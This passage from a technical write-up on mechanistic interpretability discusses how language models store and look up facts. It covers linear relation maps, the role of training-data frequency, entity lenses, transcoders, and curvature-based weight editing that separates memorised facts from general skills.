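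The contrast with athletes is partly measured and partly inferred. Researchers have found that a table with reusable entries gives interpretable features and mostly interpretable links between them. The claim that arbitrary tables don't is inferred from the memorisation argument and from the failure to find such structure in the athlete study.

### Relations that a linear map recovers

Facts about capitals are as arbitrary as facts about sports, since nothing about the word "France" implies Paris. Yet a model may retrieve them in a very regular way once it has processed the name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by replacing most of the model with one formula per relation:

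o ≈ βWs + b.

Here s is the vector at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and o is the final vector, which determines the model's answer. W is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the relation, b is a constant vector, and β is a number above 1 that scales up W, which is otherwise too weak.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear formula on 47 relations in GPT-J, including factual, linguistic and commonsense ones, using only facts that the model had recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It worked well for a country's largest city and badly for a company's chief executive.

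A linear map is evidence that an attribute is readable, but not that its lookup is. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the formula to the name's raw embedding instead of the middle-layer vector, it did much worse. The early layers had to add the information first, and the formula starts from their output. When the formula works, information about the attribute has a similar format for every subject, as a shared "plays basketball" direction would provide.

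A failure to find a linear map is harder to interpret, because some relations that look nonlinear may just need more examples. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear map from the subject to the answer's output embedding, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that they did find one, using a larger dataset and a different training objective.

How often a fact appears in the training text matters here as well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in that text. They then used each relation's linear map to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences. Relations reliably had success rates above 90%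 once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this was true no matter how early in training the average passed that level.

A thousand co-occurrences in OLMo 7B's 2 trillion training tokens is one per 2 billion tokens. The subjects may occur more often without the object, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a model seems able to store an attribute in a readable format even for entities far too rare to get their own feature in any existing dictionary. If so, we should be able to read the attribute end of the path for many facts even when we can't read the entity end.

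Frequency was a weaker predictor in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps to the model and compared the maps' answers with the model's. They matched 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. Across 28 relations, the match rate had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence. This doesn't contradict the result from Merullo and colleagues, who measured successful edits instead of matching answers.

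A better predictor was how strongly the model already associated the name with the answer. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, "[name] is known for", and estimated which words the vector at the name would promote, a readout they called an entity lens. The higher the lens ranked the model's eventual answer, the better the linear map worked, with a correlation of 0.74, even though the lens used no information about the relation. The correlation was weaker in some other models, at 0.43 in GPT-J.

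Some linear maps succeed without using much information from the name. The map for the gender of a first name did 29 percentage points better than the lens predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. The map for universities also did surprisingly well, but the test checks only the first token, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer began with "University". These maps would look like evidence of a readable attribute, even though much of their success comes from a default answer that is often right.

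Attributes that one can guess from the name should have the most readable paths, though this prediction is only plausible and hasn't been tested. GPT-2's transcoder feature for endings such as "kowski" could have a single link to Poland that serves thousands of people, just as the link from 6 and 9 serves 100 sums. Exceptions, such as the nationality of an American with a Polish surname, would still need separate entries.

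### One token, two tokens and shared surnames

The form of the name determines how much work the early layers have to do before they can look anything up.

| Name | What identifies the entity | What the lookup needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | One token | Nothing, since the embedding table has a vector for it |
| Serena Williams | Mostly the first name | Little, if only one Serena is well known |
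| Pietro Mennea | A rare surname in two pieces | An AND of the pieces |
| Michael Jordan | Two common tokens together | An AND of first name and surname |

The first row is the only one where the model has a unit for the entity without having to build it. Dallas is therefore a poor guide to athletes. This also limits the Anthropic frequency rule, because the researchers tested only concepts with one-word names. A two-word name of the same frequency could well be less likely to get its own feature.

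Facts about people with rare surnames should be more likely to have readable paths. The parallelogram rule is a problem only because crossed names such as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan might belong to real people in other sports. If no other known person is called Mennea, a unit can respond to the surname alone without misfiring on a crossed name. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of the transcoder studies compares rare surnames with common ones.

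Rohweder and colleagues found cases where the entity lens seemed to return words related to something else that shared part of the subject's name. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, it ranked "whistlebl" first, apparently because he shares his surname with a Norwegian law firm, Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, which is known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned "machining", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

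In these cases, the last few tokens seem to determine which entity the vector represents. A transcoder could produce a readable path from such a name, but the path would start from the wrong person. Rohweder and colleagues took their examples from the relations where the lens did worst, so they don't show how common the problem is. The examples also show only what the vector promotes, and the model might still give the right answer when the prompt mentions acting.

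Even for common phrases, whether a transcoder has a feature specific to one depends on how it was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared an ordinary transcoder with a "Matryoshka" one, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also work on their own. The best features in each were equally good at detecting two-word phrases. But the text that activated these features most strongly contained the right phrase only 2.6% of the time in the ordinary transcoder and 21.7% in the Matryoshka one. A feature can evidently detect a phrase well while responding even more strongly to something else, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan graph.

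### How facts and skills sit in the weights

All this evidence concerns activations, which a transcoder may misdescribe. Another approach is to test directly whether models store facts and general skills in different parts of their weights.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the MLP matrices of OLMo 2 7B into components according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of them, averaged over ordinary text. This sensitivity is called curvature. For each matrix, they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g at the output, and averaged them into

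A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is one component of the matrix, and that component's estimated curvature is λμ.

Averaging sensitivity over many texts can rank shared components above narrow ones. Suppose one component has a sensitivity of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another has a sensitivity of 100 on one text and 0 on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the narrow component ranks much lower, although it is crucial for its one text.

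The researchers deleted the low-curvature components from two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They compared the model's accuracy before and after the deletion.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
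| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recalling a fact therefore depends much more on narrow components than finding the same kind of fact in a supplied text does. The damage also varied by relation, from a 78% drop in accuracy on companies' chief executives to almost no change on countries' largest cities. The relations that lost the most accuracy were roughly those with the fewest co-occurrences and the worst linear maps, although that ranking came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

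Arithmetic does not fit a simple division between rules and tables. Its features are the most readable of any task discussed here, yet the edit damaged it more than factual recall. On one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums or need narrow components for precise calculation. Either way, a computation can be easy to interpret and still depend on weights that little else uses.

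Narrow components also do not imply entity-to-attribute paths, because the experiment measures how widely the model uses a component, not how many neurons the component involves. In a matrix memory with random vectors, each fact's term matters only for its own entity but changes weights throughout the matrix. Deleting low-curvature components could damage that memory just as it would damage a layer with one neuron per athlete.

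The edited layers are also well past the point where models of this size usually finish processing a name. Applying the result to the lookup itself would mean assuming that early layers behave the same way, and there is reason to doubt that. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small image classifier on real photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, then used a more exact measure of curvature. When they kept only about the top 45 directions in the first layer, the network preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but recognised less than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated performance on the photographs from performance on the noise images.

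Experiments on small transformers trained on regression problems give some support for the special role of MLP layers. Deleting low-curvature directions from a middle MLP layer hurt performance on problems the model had memorised and improved it on new ones. The same deletion in the adjacent attention layer only hurt performance.

### Single facts and chains

A question that chains two facts together gives researchers an intermediate answer to find. If the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by looking up Texas first, some layer has to write Texas to the residual stream in a form that later layers can use. Recalling an athlete's sport has no intermediate answer. The readable part of a chain is therefore mostly an attribute feature, and each step to or from an intermediate answer is still a lookup.

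With current tools, the middle step of a chain isn't always readable. Swapping only the intermediate features usually worked for Birardi and Paulo's questions about books but almost never for those about paintings. A model could also skip the middle step by storing a direct association, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin suggests.

Questions about capitals also have other advantages, since many places have short, common names and countries' capitals are among the relations that linear maps recover best. The success of graphs for such questions can't show which advantage matters. To find out, researchers would need to vary one property at a time, for example by comparing equally famous people whose names are one or two tokens long.

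Training can change how well a model carries out a chain of steps without changing the facts it uses. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 3 7B either on new facts or on ways of combining facts. The two kinds of training changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions and at different depths. Qwen3 carried out a seven-step chain in the right format but used the wrong facts after one kind of training, and after another it recalled every fact in a branching problem but combined them in the wrong order.

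The models wrote these steps out as text, so the result may not apply to chains that a model completes within one token. The paper also links the facts to late layers, whereas the athlete study found the lookup in early ones. As with editing, training may add a new fact in different layers from those where the model looks up an old one.
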